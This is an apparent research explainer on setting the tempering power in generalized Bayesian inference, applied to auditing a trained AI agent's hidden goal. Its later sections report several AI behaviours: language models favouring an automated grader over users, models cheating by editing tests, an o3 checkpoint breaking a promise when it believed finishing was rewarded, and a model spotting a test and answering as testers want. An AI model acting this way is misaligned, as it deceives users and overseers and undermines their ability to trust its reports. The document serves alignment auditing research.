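They measure learning by how much an observation changes the slope of the log belief, squared and averaged over the prior. At full power, this is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, which they call Δ. A power of η multiplies the slope by η and the squared slope by η², so the two experimenters learn the same amount when

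η = √(average Δ under the best-fitting version of the model ÷ average Δ in the actual data)

In one example, the model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, but the data have a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44. With the prior used there, the power settles at about 0.68 as data accumulate. A power of 3.33/14.44, or 0.23, would give the posterior the right width. At 0.68, a 95% interval would contain the best-fitting value only about 75% of the time. The formula often gives too high a power in this way. In this example, whenever the data vary more than the model allows, the formula's power is at least the square root of the power that would correct the width.

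The formula requires an unknown that varies smoothly, so it doesn't apply to a list of goals. Holmes and Walker also try a version that does, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. But in the maze, either answer moves an even belief to 80:20, so the tester learns the same amount from any agent, and this version gives a power of 1 even for an agent that chooses its path by coin flip.

### Matching the real spread of the estimate

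Lyddon, Holmes and Walker proposed another method in 2019, which Wu and Martin describe. The analyst gives the observations random weights, finds the parameter value that best fits the weighted data, and repeats this many times. This is a form of bootstrap, and the spread of the fitted values approximates how much the estimate would vary between data sets. The analyst then chooses the power that gives the posterior a matching spread. For one unknown, the large-sample formula is

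η = V ÷ Λ

where V is the average curvature of the log loss at the best-fitting value and Λ is the variance of its slope. With several unknowns, V and Λ are matrices and the formula becomes tr(VΛ⁻¹V) ÷ tr(V), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the counts above, it gives 0.23.

The formula doesn't apply to a list of goals either, but a tester can still use the idea behind it. If the tester repeatedly gives the fifty answers random weights, "reach the corner" fits better than "reach the cheese" about 8% of the time. A power of 0.18 gives the posterior the same odds, about 12 to one in favor of "reach the cheese".

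Syring and Martin, also in 2019, aimed directly at coverage. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the parameter value that best fits the observed data.
2. Create many new data sets by drawing observations from the original with replacement.
3. Calculate a 95% credible set for each new data set at the current power, and count how many contain the value from step 1.
4. Raise the power if the share is above 95% and lower it if the share is below. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments until the power settles.

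With only two goals, coverage gives this algorithm little information. At full power, the 95% set leaves out "reach the cheese" only if corner answers lead by at least four, which happens in 3% of the new data sets. Coverage is therefore 97%, so the algorithm raises the power. Above about 1.06, a lead of two is enough, and coverage drops to 94%. The power settles near 1.06, where the original data give odds of more than two million to one. Checking coverage at the 95% level doesn't show whether such extreme odds are justified.

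### Checking the model's predictions

Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, needed a faster method because a single fit of their model can take hours, and repeating it for hundreds of resampled data sets would be impractical. The model infers how the meanings of a word changed over time from the words around it, and it treats those surrounding words as independent although they are not.

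One method is to fit the model at each power from 1 downward in steps of 0.1, simulate new data sets from each posterior, and calculate the share of them that have a lower log-likelihood than the real data. This share is high at full power, because the model follows the real data too closely, and it falls as the power does. The method selects the lowest power at which the share is still above 10%.

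Zafar and Nicholls developed the method on data for three ancient Greek words and tested it on ten English data sets. In every case, the chosen power predicted word meanings better than Bayes' rule did. They describe the work as exploratory and say it is easy to construct examples where the method fails.

The maze is one such example, because its candidate goals fit the data too badly rather than too closely. In data simulated under "reach the cheese", the agent takes the cheese path about 40 times in 50, and only about 0.03% of simulated series fit worse than the real one. The share is even smaller under "reach the corner", so no power passes the check. The tester learns that the list of goals is wrong, but not which power to use with it.

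In *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, Thomas and Corander (2019) update on one part of the data and choose the power whose posterior best predicts the rest. To check the fit, they then train a classifier to tell real data from simulated data. If it succeeds, some misfit remains.

In one example, the model assumed a standard deviation of 0.1 for data whose real standard deviation was 3.01. After an update on 1,000 observations, the best power for prediction was about one in a million. The classifier detected no remaining misfit because the posterior for the mean was wide enough to make up for the missing noise. But that posterior had a standard deviation of about 3, while 1,000 such observations determine the mean to within about 0.1. A power of about one in a thousand would have given the posterior the right width.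 The best power for prediction can therefore be very different from the best power for estimating a model's parameters.

### Treating the power as unknown

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) explain in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* that it isn't justified to give the power its own prior and infer it together with everything else from the same data. In the maze, for example, raising a probability below 1 to a smaller power makes it larger, so treating the tempered likelihood as an ordinary likelihood would favor a power of zero whatever the agent did.

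Rescaling the tempered probabilities to add up to one avoids this but makes the power an ordinary parameter of a new model. In the two-path maze, choosing the power amounts to choosing the slip rate, and 30 cheese answers out of 50 give a power of about 0.29. This works because the two goals are mirror images. But in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, giving the power a prior failed because it favored values close to 1.

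Lee and colleagues instead set some data aside and use them only to learn about the power. They propose two versions with different aims:

- For prediction, they multiply the prior on each power by the probability that its posterior gives to each reserved observation separately.
- For estimation, they multiply it by the probability that its posterior gives to all the reserved observations together. With enough reserved data, this favors powers whose posterior puts a high probability on the best-fitting value.

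Suppose the maze tester reserves fifty more answers, and 30 are again for the cheese. The prediction version favors a power of 0.05, which predicts this 60% rate. The odds at that power are only 2 to 1, and the reserved answers are almost 190 times as probable under it as under full power.

The estimation version hardly distinguishes between the powers. The probability of "reach the cheese" is 50% at a power of zero, 98% at 0.29 and almost 100% at one, so the reserved answers can't favor any power over another by more than a factor of two. More reserved answers wouldn't help, because this limit comes from the original fifty answers.

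Lee and colleagues report that their approach gave better results than standard Bayesian inference on simulated test data and found optimal or nearly optimal powers in a large text analysis. It also lets the analyst carry uncertainty about the power into the final belief. Its disadvantage for a goal tester is that reserved answers don't count as evidence about the goal.

### How four of the methods compare

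A tester could thus arrive at a power of 0.05, 0.18, 1 or 1.06 from the same fifty answers. Wu and Martin examined which methods give reliable intervals by comparing SafeBayes with the methods of Holmes and Walker, Lyddon and colleagues, and Syring and Martin.

The main regression experiment estimated four coefficients with a model that assumed equal noise everywhere, but the actual noise depended on one of the inputs. In the most severe case, its standard deviation was 1 for the top 5% of that input's values, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 0.01 for the bottom 5%. In another experiment, the noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. Each setting used 1,000 simulated data sets.

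They also estimated the threshold in a medical measurement above which patients are more likely than not to report that a treatment worked. Here the model assumed the wrong curve for how the probability of such a report rises with the measurement. They simulated 500 data sets per setting, and the table shows how often nominal 95% regions contained the value they were meant to cover.

| Setting | Observations | SafeBayes | Matching information | Matching the bootstrap | Matching coverage |
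|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly uneven noise | 100 | 94% | 93% | 89% | 95% |
| Very uneven noise | 100 | 87% | 80% | 38% | 98% |
| Very uneven noise | 400 | 84% | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Heaviest tails | 100 | 97% | 96% | 81% | 97% |
| Very wrong curve | 100 | 75% | 73% | 73% | 74% |
| Very wrong curve | 400 | 29% | 23% | 24% | 24% |

When the model was only slightly wrong, most of the methods did well. With very uneven noise, only Syring and Martin's algorithm reached the stated coverage. At 100 observations, its average power was 0.54, compared with 0.75 for SafeBayes, 0.94 for Holmes and Walker's formula and 2.45 for the bootstrap formula. All four methods gave about equally accurate average estimates, so the differences in coverage came from the width of the posterior.

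No method helped with the very wrong curve, because the posterior was centered in the wrong place and more data only made it narrower there. Wu and Martin then dropped the curve and used a Gibbs posterior for the threshold itself, with a loss that counts wrong predictions. Coverage still depended on the power. With 400 observations, coverage rose to 96% with Syring and Martin's algorithm, which set an average power of 0.23, but was only 62% with SafeBayes, which set an average power of 0.97.

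Syring and Martin's algorithm was the most reliable in these comparisons, as expected, because it is designed for coverage. Wu and Martin note that nobody had formally proved that it achieves valid coverage. It also requires a lot of computation, since the analyst has to calculate posteriors for many resampled data sets at each power.

### Fixing the power before the first test

All of these methods require data, but an adaptive tester needs a power before the first test, because the power affects which test looks best. The answers then depend on which tests the tester selected using that power. A power estimated from those answers may be wrong for other tests, as it would be for the agent that prefers the cheese only when the cheese is near.

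Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the tempering power as part of the prior. The experimenter decides before seeing any data how far the real world might be from the model, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. They describe this as a subjective choice, like the choice of prior beliefs.

Their game between the tester and nature converts such a radius into a tempering power. For one run at a decision square with even odds, the worst nature can do within the radius is make the agent follow its goal less consistently. The tester can therefore start from the lowest plausible rate at which the agent follows its goal.

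| Lowest rate the tester allows for | Radius | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 bits | 1 |
| 70% | 0.04 bits | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.15 bits | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.32 bits | 0 |

These powers equal the largest safe powers for agents with those rates. At a radius of 0.32 bits or more, some distribution within the radius makes the answer independent of the goal, so the test has no guaranteed value.

The radius that matches a given power changes with the belief, so the tester has to decide which of the two to hold fixed. At odds of 58 to one, a radius of only 0.02 bits is enough to make another run worthless. A tester who keeps the radius at 0.15 bits would therefore see no value in continuing, while one who keeps the power at 0.29 would still see some.

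The radius also has to be chosen. In the simulations by Abdulsamad and colleagues, the power with the lowest error differed between the two problems, and they could identify it only because they knew the true values. They also warn that preparing for the worst case can lead to overly conservative designs.

### Deriving the discount from an error rate

A tester who can bound the agent's error rate can choose the discount from that bound alone. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studies a search for the right hypothesis among N, where each hypothesis predicts yes or no for every question. If the answers contain no errors, the searcher repeatedly asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly and discards those that disagree with the answer. With 1,024 hypotheses and perfectly even splits, this takes ten questions.

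If answers can be wrong, a simple remedy is to ask each question many times and take the majority answer, but this can make the test much longer. To find the right one of 1,024 hypotheses with 99% probability, Nowak's bound for this method calls for 77 repetitions of each question if 20% of answers are wrong, and 691 if 40% are.

Nowak's better method keeps a weight for every hypothesis. After each answer, the searcher multiplies the weights of the hypotheses that agree with it by 1 − β and the weights of those that disagree by β, where β is a constant between 0 and 1/2, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A hypothesis can therefore recover from a few wrong answers. Under a condition that makes nearly even splits available, the method finds the right hypothesis with high probability after a number of questions proportional to log N, where N is the number of hypotheses. Repeating each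 question instead adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

For the maze tester, β works like a power. With β = 0.4, a cheese answer multiplies the odds on "reach the cheese" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A power of 0.29 has the same effect with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The safe-power condition holds in every maze if β is at least as large as the agent's highest error rate. A tester who is sure the agent strays from its goal at most 40% of the time can set β to 0.4 before the first test, and the limit that Ville's inequality places on misleading odds will apply.

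But a cautious limit slows the search. If the agent strays only 20% of the time, a tester with β = 0.4 needs about 57 tests on average to reach odds of a million to one, compared with 17 at full power. *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) describes assuming a known error rate as a limitation and suggests putting a prior on the rate instead. The tester could then learn that the agent is more consistent than assumed, which could reduce the number of tests needed.

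Nowak assumes that the list includes a hypothesis whose prediction is correct more than half the time for every question. "Reach the cheese" meets this standard for an agent that takes the cheese path 60% of the time in every maze, even though the hypothesis gives the wrong probabilities. It fails for the agent whose preference changes with distance, because the hypothesis is wrong 70% of the time in far mazes. Nowak also proposes a version for cases where no hypothesis on the list meets the standard.

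The errors must also be independent, even when the searcher repeats a question. This requirement rules out an agent that always makes the same choice in the same maze.

### Adjusting the power as errors come in

In *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, Li and Luo (2026) change the power during the search. Bayesian optimization looks for the highest point of an unknown function using a limited number of noisy measurements. After each measurement, the algorithm updates a model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every point, then uses both to choose where to measure next. If the model becomes overconfident, the search can stay near a mediocre peak.

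Their rule extends Holmes and Walker's formula. It compares the errors the model expected with those it actually made:

η = √(average of (posterior variance + noise variance) ÷ average of (posterior variance + squared prediction error))

The algorithm lowers the power when prediction errors are larger than expected, and it never sets the power above 1. Each error comes from a forecast made before the measurement, using the posterior at full power.

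Li and Luo prove that, under their conditions, the power approaches 1 if the model's errors about the function die out. If an average squared error of b² remains, the power approaches a limit below 1:

√((posterior variance + noise variance) ÷ (posterior variance + noise variance + b²))

Early in a search, the rule lowers the power somewhat even when the model is correct, because the prediction errors still reflect the model's ordinary uncertainty, which the denominator already includes once. For example, if the posterior and noise variances are equal, substituting expected values gives a power of about 0.82.

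Their main theorem concerns regret, the total amount by which the measured points fall short of the highest one. For a fixed power and T measurements, the bound is roughly proportional to

(B + √(η × A)) × √(γT ÷ ln(1 + η/σ²))

Here σ² is the noise variance, B measures how complex the function is, and γ is the most information that T measurements could provide under the tempered model. A is γ plus some logarithmic terms. Lowering the power reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise, but not necessarily the part that contains B, so the theorem doesn't justify making the power as small as possible. Li and Luo leave open whether a similar bound holds when the power changes during the search.

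They tested the rule on 61 versions of standard optimization problems, with four kinds of noise and three ways of choosing the next point. Each comparison used five runs per problem. Tempering won on more problems than it lost in nine of the twelve combinations, and tied in one. Its best result was 39 wins and 17 losses, with ordinary noise and expected improvement, a common method that weighs the chance and size of an improvement. When expected improvement was used with heavy-tailed noise, tempering won on 28 problems and lost on 31.

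Results were also mixed in a search for a strongly magnetic alloy of iron, gallium and palladium. The search was based on a model fitted to 278 real measurements. The table shows the highest signal found after 30 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| How the algorithm chose the next point | Full power | Adjusted power |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 5.39 | 6.26 |
| Expected improvement | 6.21 | 7.26 |
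| More weight on large improvements | 7.44 | 6.77 |
| Entropy search | 6.54 | 6.11 |

Tempering helped the two methods that explore less and hurt the two that explore more. A method at full power had the highest average, so for some searches, changing how the algorithm chooses points may work as well as changing the power.

A goal tester could apply the same rule by scoring cheese answers as 1 and corner answers as 0. Once the belief has settled on "reach the cheese", the model's expected squared error is 0.16. For the 60% agent, the actual average is 0.28, so the power approaches √(0.16/0.28), or 0.76. At that power, a surplus of ten would still give odds of about 36,000 to one. The guarantee from Ville's inequality doesn't apply, because the power is well above 0.29.

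The rule also depends on which mazes the tester has run. If the agent follows "reach the cheese" 80% of the time in near mazes and the tester runs only those, the errors match the model and the power approaches 1, even if the agent behaves differently in far mazes. For the power to reflect behavior in both kinds of maze, the tester would have to run some far mazes even when they rank low.

Barlas and colleagues write that experimental design still lacks a suitable way to choose the power. Li and Luo's rule comes close because it works while the data are still arriving, but they built it to find the maximum of a function rather than the right hypothesis. They list adaptive experimental design and testing as possible extensions.

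## Choosing the tempering level for a trained agent

When choosing the tempering power, a tester of a trained agent can collect evidence that most statisticians can't. The tester can return the agent to the same state and repeat a test, or run many copies at once. The developer can also train reference agents toward known goals to measure how often the testing procedure reaches a wrong conclusion.

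### What repeated runs can show

Suppose the maze agent takes the cheese path in 60 of 100 different mazes. It might choose at random each time, with a 60% chance of the cheese, or it might follow a fixed rule that leads to the cheese in 60% of mazes. Running it ten times in each of ten mazes would usually show which, because under a fixed rule every run in the same maze ends the same way.

The difference affects how much weight the tester should give each run. If runs in the same maze have correlation ρ, then m runs carry as much information about the agent's average rate as m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.2, ten runs count as 3.6, so the tester should raise the runs' likelihood to a power of about 0.36. Under a fixed rule, the correlation is 1, so ten runs count as one.

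Repeated runs are much less useful for finding the largest safe power. At a cheese rate of exactly 60%, this power is 0.29. But 60 cheese answers in 100 independent runs give a 95% interval for the rate of 50.4% to 69.6%, which corresponds to powers from 0.01 to 0.60 by the same formula. With a surplus of ten cheese answers, the odds on "reach the cheese" would be 1.2 to one at the lowest of these powers and about 4,000 to one at the highest.

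| Runs, of which 60% end at the cheese | 95% interval for the rate | Largest safe power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% | 0.01 to 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 57.0% to 63.0% | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 59.0% to 61.0% | 0.26 to 0.32 |

A thousand runs may be practical in a small maze but not in a task that takes the agent hours. More runs also reduce only the error due to chance. They don't show what the agent would do in kinds of maze the tester left out, or whether an unlisted goal produced the 60%.

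### Calibration on reference agents

Instead of estimating the power from a formula, the tester can measure how often each power leads to a wrong conclusion:

1. Fix everything about the procedure except the power: the candidate goals, the prior, the available tests, the rule for choosing among them, the stopping rule and the maximum number of tests.
2. Train reference agents toward known goals that are not on the list, and confirm by other means that each agent learned its goal.
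3. Run the whole adaptive procedure on every reference agent at several powers.
4. For each power, record how often the tester becomes confident of a wrong goal.
5. Keep the largest power with an acceptable error rate, and use it on the target agent.

If training agents toward unlisted goals is impractical, the tester can use agents trained toward listed goals and remove each agent's goal from the list before testing that agent.

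For example, suppose the reference agents want a key that lies on the cheese path in half of the mazes and on the corner path in the rest. They take each path half the time, so any confident conclusion that they want the cheese or the corner is wrong. The tester stops when it is 99% sure of either goal, or after 100 tests. The last column of the table shows the downside of caution when the agent does follow a listed goal 80% of the time.

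| Power | Surplus needed to be 99% sure | Series that end in a confident wrong conclusion | Average tests for an agent that follows a listed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 90% | 12 |
| 0.29 | 12 | 46% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 18% | 28 |
| 0.15 | 23 | 4% | 38 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 0.1% | 57 |

A tester who accepts a 5% error rate would choose a power of 0.15, but this choice is valid only for the budget of 100 tests. No positive power meets the safe-power condition for the key agents, so their surplus eventually reaches any limit. With a budget of 1,000 tests, the error rate at that power would be 88%.

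The tester also needs many reference agents, because repeated runs of one agent share its goal and quirks. Even if the procedure makes no mistakes, it takes 59 independently trained agents to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. These should be new agents, since the tempering power that did best on the agents used to choose it may have done so partly by luck.

This procedure adapts Syring and Martin's coverage calibration, which did best on coverage in Wu and Martin's comparison. A tester has no data to resample before the first test, so the procedure uses reference agents with known goals instead of resampled data sets. Neither Barlas and colleagues nor Abdulsamad and colleagues set their powers this way in their work on tempered test design, but researchers have used parts of the procedure with robots and language models.

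### Do reference agents err as the target does?

Calibration works only if the reference agents make the same kinds of errors as the target. Suppose the tester calibrates on agents that follow a listed goal 80% of the time and stops each series when 99% sure. Without tempering, the conclusion is wrong in 0.4% of series, so the tester sees no need to temper. But if the target follows its goal only 60% of the time, the same test is wrong in 16% of series.

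In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this premise. They test whose preferences a language model follows when its users, its developer and the automated grader that scores it in training have different preferences. They train one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and the users prefer the opposite style, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. They measure this effect as the difference between the two copies in the log odds of using a given style.

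The method was tested on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One was trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. Each version's intended authority was compared with the other two and with EU law on four sets of coding tasks. The results favored the intended authority in 33 of the 36 comparisons. All three errors came from the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader over users on three of the four sets.

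Højmark and colleagues blame the training of that version rather than their method. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and training moved it toward the users on all four sets, though not always far enough. Their explanation is plausible, but if a tester calibrating a procedure blames the reference agent for every wrong answer, the measured error rate will be zero however bad the procedure is. Before running the procedure, the tester therefore has to decide which agents learned their goals, and then count every error. Højmark and colleagues checked their models separately and found that the user-pleasing version had learned its goal least robustly.

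Similar training can also produce agents that differ greatly in consistency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding problems where both models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The difference may arise partly because the documents described OpenAI, which is less relevant to a model from another company.

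A single model can change a great deal during training. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, on a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise. The late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Averaged over the two conditions, the late version did what it believed the grader rewarded 89% of the time, and the early version did so 58% of the time. If a tester ran both conditions equally often and considered two candidate goals, one predicting this behavior 80% of the time and the other 20%, the largest safe power would be about 1.5 for the late version and 0.23 for the early one.

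The reference agents used to calibrate the tempering level should come from the same model as the target, at a similar stage of training. The tester can compare them with the target on measures that don't require knowing the target's goal, such as how often an agent repeats a choice from the same state, or how often it acts differently when all the candidate goals predict the same action. If the target falls outside the reference agents' range on these measures, the calibration doesn't apply to it.

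A target inside that range may still differ from the reference agents in ways these measures miss. Højmark and colleagues warn that their trained versions learned from relatively few examples and probably picked up surface patterns instead of deep preferences. They also show transcripts in which a model treats a stated grader preference as a trap and chooses what it expects the testers to want. Reference agents that never suspect a test would not make this error, and a target could make it every time the test is repeated from the same state.

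### Correlated answers in language model tests

A likelihood at full power assumes that the answers are independent once the goal is known. Højmark and colleagues used three coding styles, including the choice between single and double quotation marks. In models trained to please one authority, the styles mostly gave very similar patterns of preference among the authorities. The researchers take this as a sign that all three styles measure the same disposition.

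Agreement of this kind is harmless if the goal causes it, because each candidate goal already predicts it. Shared errors are a problem because a tester who treats the three styles as independent counts one error three times. This would happen if the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about users, which would shift all three styles toward the grader. If the styles shared all their error, the right power would be one third. Reference agents help detect shared errors because their goals are known, so any remaining agreement between their errors must have another cause. For example, the user-pleasing model's three errors all favored the grader.

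Each training run can also add an error shared by all the answers from that trained copy. Højmark and colleagues collected hundreds of answers from each copy, but usually trained only one copy per setting. They repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final share of answers in the style they measured ranged from 82% to 86%. With 200 to 245 usable answers per run, chance alone would produce about that much spread, so differences between training runs added little. But any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully separate runs could vary more.

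### When the audit leaves out the goal

An early version of the same method shows how omitting a goal from the list of candidates can mislead a tester. Højmark and colleagues gave models documents about only one authority at a time. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law preferred a certain style, it inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. A tester whose list included EU law but not OpenAI's leadership would have concluded that the model follows EU law, and tempering would only have delayed this conclusion.

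Setting two authorities against each other removes this error if one of them is the right one. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an authority they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published specification for model behavior, could influence the model more than the grader does. To help measure this risk, a tester could take their trained models, remove each model's own authority from the list, and record how often the procedure assigns high probability to another.

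In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule without tempering to infer a language model's goal. They describe the goal as a reward, a weighted sum of features of the text, and infer the weights. In the main experiment, they trained models to write less toxic text and paired each trained model's completion of a prompt with the original model's. Under a given reward, the probability of preferring the trained model's text is a logistic function of the difference in reward between the two completions. They processed the pairs in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

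The paper's main evidence that the rounds reduce ambiguity is that the posterior narrows. The log determinant of its covariance matrix, which measures its volume, was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Yet the five-round version predicted the preferred text in 75.2% of pairs, compared with 76.0% for the one-round version. The five-round version was somewhat better at classifying individual texts as toxic or non-toxic.

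Bou and colleagues suggest that a posterior that widens would signal conflicting data or a wrong model. But in their setup, it can't widen if the calculation finds its optimum. They approximate the posterior by independent normal distributions, one per weight, and setting the derivative of their objective to zero gives

new precision = old precision + α² × sum over pairs of (feature difference)² × average of P(1 − P)

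Precision is one divided by the variance, α is a fixed scale, and P is the probability the model gives to the preferred text, averaged over the posterior. The term added to the precision is never negative, so even a pair that contradicts all the earlier ones leaves the posterior narrower or unchanged. Tempering shrinks this term but can't make it negative, so a tester can't take narrowing as evidence that the inferred goal is right.

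In a more informative experiment, Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the inferred reward. From the second round on, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, but the first round's reward led the model to produce incoherent fragments that merely avoided toxic words. The later rewards were therefore useful, but the researchers had chosen the objectives themselves, toxicity in the main experiment and helpfulness in another. Auditing a model with an unexpected objective would be a harder test. The researchers also acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behavior.

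Like most such methods, this one also treats the pairs as independent given the weights. Even a small correlation can matter when there are many pairs. If prompts come in groups of 100 on similar subjects, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.05, the likelihood should be raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 0.17.

### Rationality and tempering

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior, has its own setting for how much to trust each act. Researchers often assume that an agent with goal g chooses an act with probability

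exp(β × value of the act under g) ÷ (sum of exp(β × value) over all possible acts)

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the agent chooses better acts. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best act. In the maze, if the path a goal favors has a value of 1 and the other path has a value of 0, then β = ln(4) gives the usual probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

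Multiplying β by η and raising the likelihood to the power η have the same effect on the numerator of this fraction, but different effects on the normalizing sum in the denominator. The power posterior raises the original sum to the power η, while a lower β requires a new sum. If the sum is the same for every goal, as with the cheese and the corner, it cancels from the odds, so a power of 0.29 and a β of ln(1.5) give the same belief.

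The two methods can disagree when the sums differ. Suppose the alternative to "reach the cheese" is "reach the key", and the key is equally easy to reach by either path. The key goal gives each path a probability of 0.5 at any β. The agent takes the cheese path in 30 of 50 runs.

| Method | Odds after 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Full power, β = ln(4) | 68 to 1 for the key |
| Power of 0.5 | 8 to 1 for the key |
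| Half the original β | 1.7 to 1 for the cheese |

Raising the likelihood to a fixed power leaves the predictions at 80% for the cheese and 50% for the key, so the key still fits the observed 60% better. Halving β lowers the cheese prediction to 67%, which is closer to 60% than the key's 50% is. Lowering β or assuming more noise can therefore change which goal fits best, but a fixed power can't.

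A tester can also treat β as unknown and infer it along with the goal. This is ordinary Bayesian inference, because the probabilities of the possible answers under each goal still add up to one. In the cheese and corner example, if the tester considers every rate of following the goal from 50% to 100% equally likely, the odds on "reach the cheese" after 30 cheese answers in 50 runs are about 11 to one, instead of a million to one. If the agent takes each path half the time, a tester who infers β has about a 2% chance of being more than 99% sure of one goal after 100 tests, compared with 76% at full power and 27% at a power of 0.29.

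In this example, inferring β works better than choosing a fixed power. But it assumes that the agent errs independently and at the same rate in every test, so repeated runs of the same maze can still make the tester overconfident.

### Low rationality as a sign of a missing goal

If no listed goal explains an agent's behavior, the inferred β should be low for all of them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to let a robot detect when none of its listed goals explains a person's behavior. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so the posterior equals the prior, as it does when the likelihood is raised to the power zero.

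β means little until the goals have a common scale, because doubling the value of every act and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bobu and colleagues describe each goal as a vector of weights on features of the robot's motion, and scale every vector to the same length so that they can compare values of β.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's list of possible goals covered how efficient the motion was, how close the cup stayed to the table and how far it stayed from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, β was low and the belief stayed spread over all the listed goals.

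The warning failed when the person started in a different position. Some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with a high β that the person cared about the laptop. Combining these demonstrations with others that went close to the laptop lowered β again. A maze tester could make the same mistake if the agent wanted a key that usually lay near the cheese. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to be more common with longer lists of goals, because each act is more likely to fit one of them by coincidence.

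A low β can also wrongly suggest that the person's goal is missing from the robot's list. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's definition of the goal called for lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore often looked like a poor attempt at that goal, although all 12 demonstrations together identified it correctly.

Another part of the study comes close to calibration on reference agents. Bobu and colleagues told 12 people which feature of the robot's motion to correct by pushing its arm. They then analyzed each push as if the robot's model included that feature and as if it didn't, and estimated how β varied in each case. In a later study with 12 participants, the robot used these estimates to learn less from pushes that its model probably couldn't explain. This brought its motion significantly closer to the desired one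 when the model lacked the feature being corrected, and made no significant difference when the model included it.

This result supports the premise that testers can calibrate a method on one group and use it on another. But the conditions were favorable, because the calibration already included the kinds of correction that the later study used. A tester looking for an AI agent's hidden goal can't count on having trained a reference agent with a similar goal.

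### A separate power for each kind of test

Bobu and colleagues estimated β separately for each feature, because people often changed several features by accident when they meant to correct one. Statisticians do something similar with a "power prior", which gives old data less weight than new data. A goal tester can likewise give each kind of test its own power:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum over kinds of test of (power for that kind × its log likelihood ratio)

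For the agent that takes the cheese path 80% of the time in some mazes and 55% in the others, a single power for all mazes has to be 0.14 or less. If the first kind of maze is simple and the second complex, the tester can use a power of 1 in simple mazes and 0.14 in complex ones. The tester then needs an average of 7 simple mazes to become 99% sure, compared with 38 at a power of 0.14. The limit from Ville's inequality still holds, because each power is safe in its own kind of maze.

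Separate powers also change which test the tester chooses. At even odds and a shared power of 0.14, the Gibbs information gain is about 0.007 bits for both kinds of maze. With separate powers, it rises to 0.28 bits for a simple maze, so the tester runs simple mazes first. This saves tests if the agent is just less consistent in complex mazes. But the agent may look inconsistent there because it is pursuing a goal that isn't on the list, and then the tester avoids the mazes most likely to reveal that goal. Setting aside some runs for complex mazes, whatever their calculated information gain, reduces this risk.

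Each additional power also needs its own evidence. At a rate of 55%, the tester needs about 380 independent runs before a 95% interval for the rate excludes 50%, a rate at which no positive power is safe. Calibrating several powers at once on reference agents would require trying many combinations. The tester can try fewer by setting the ratios between the powers from the reference agents' error rates in each kind of test, then multiplying all the powers by one common factor. The tester can calibrate that factor by running the whole procedure, as with a single power.
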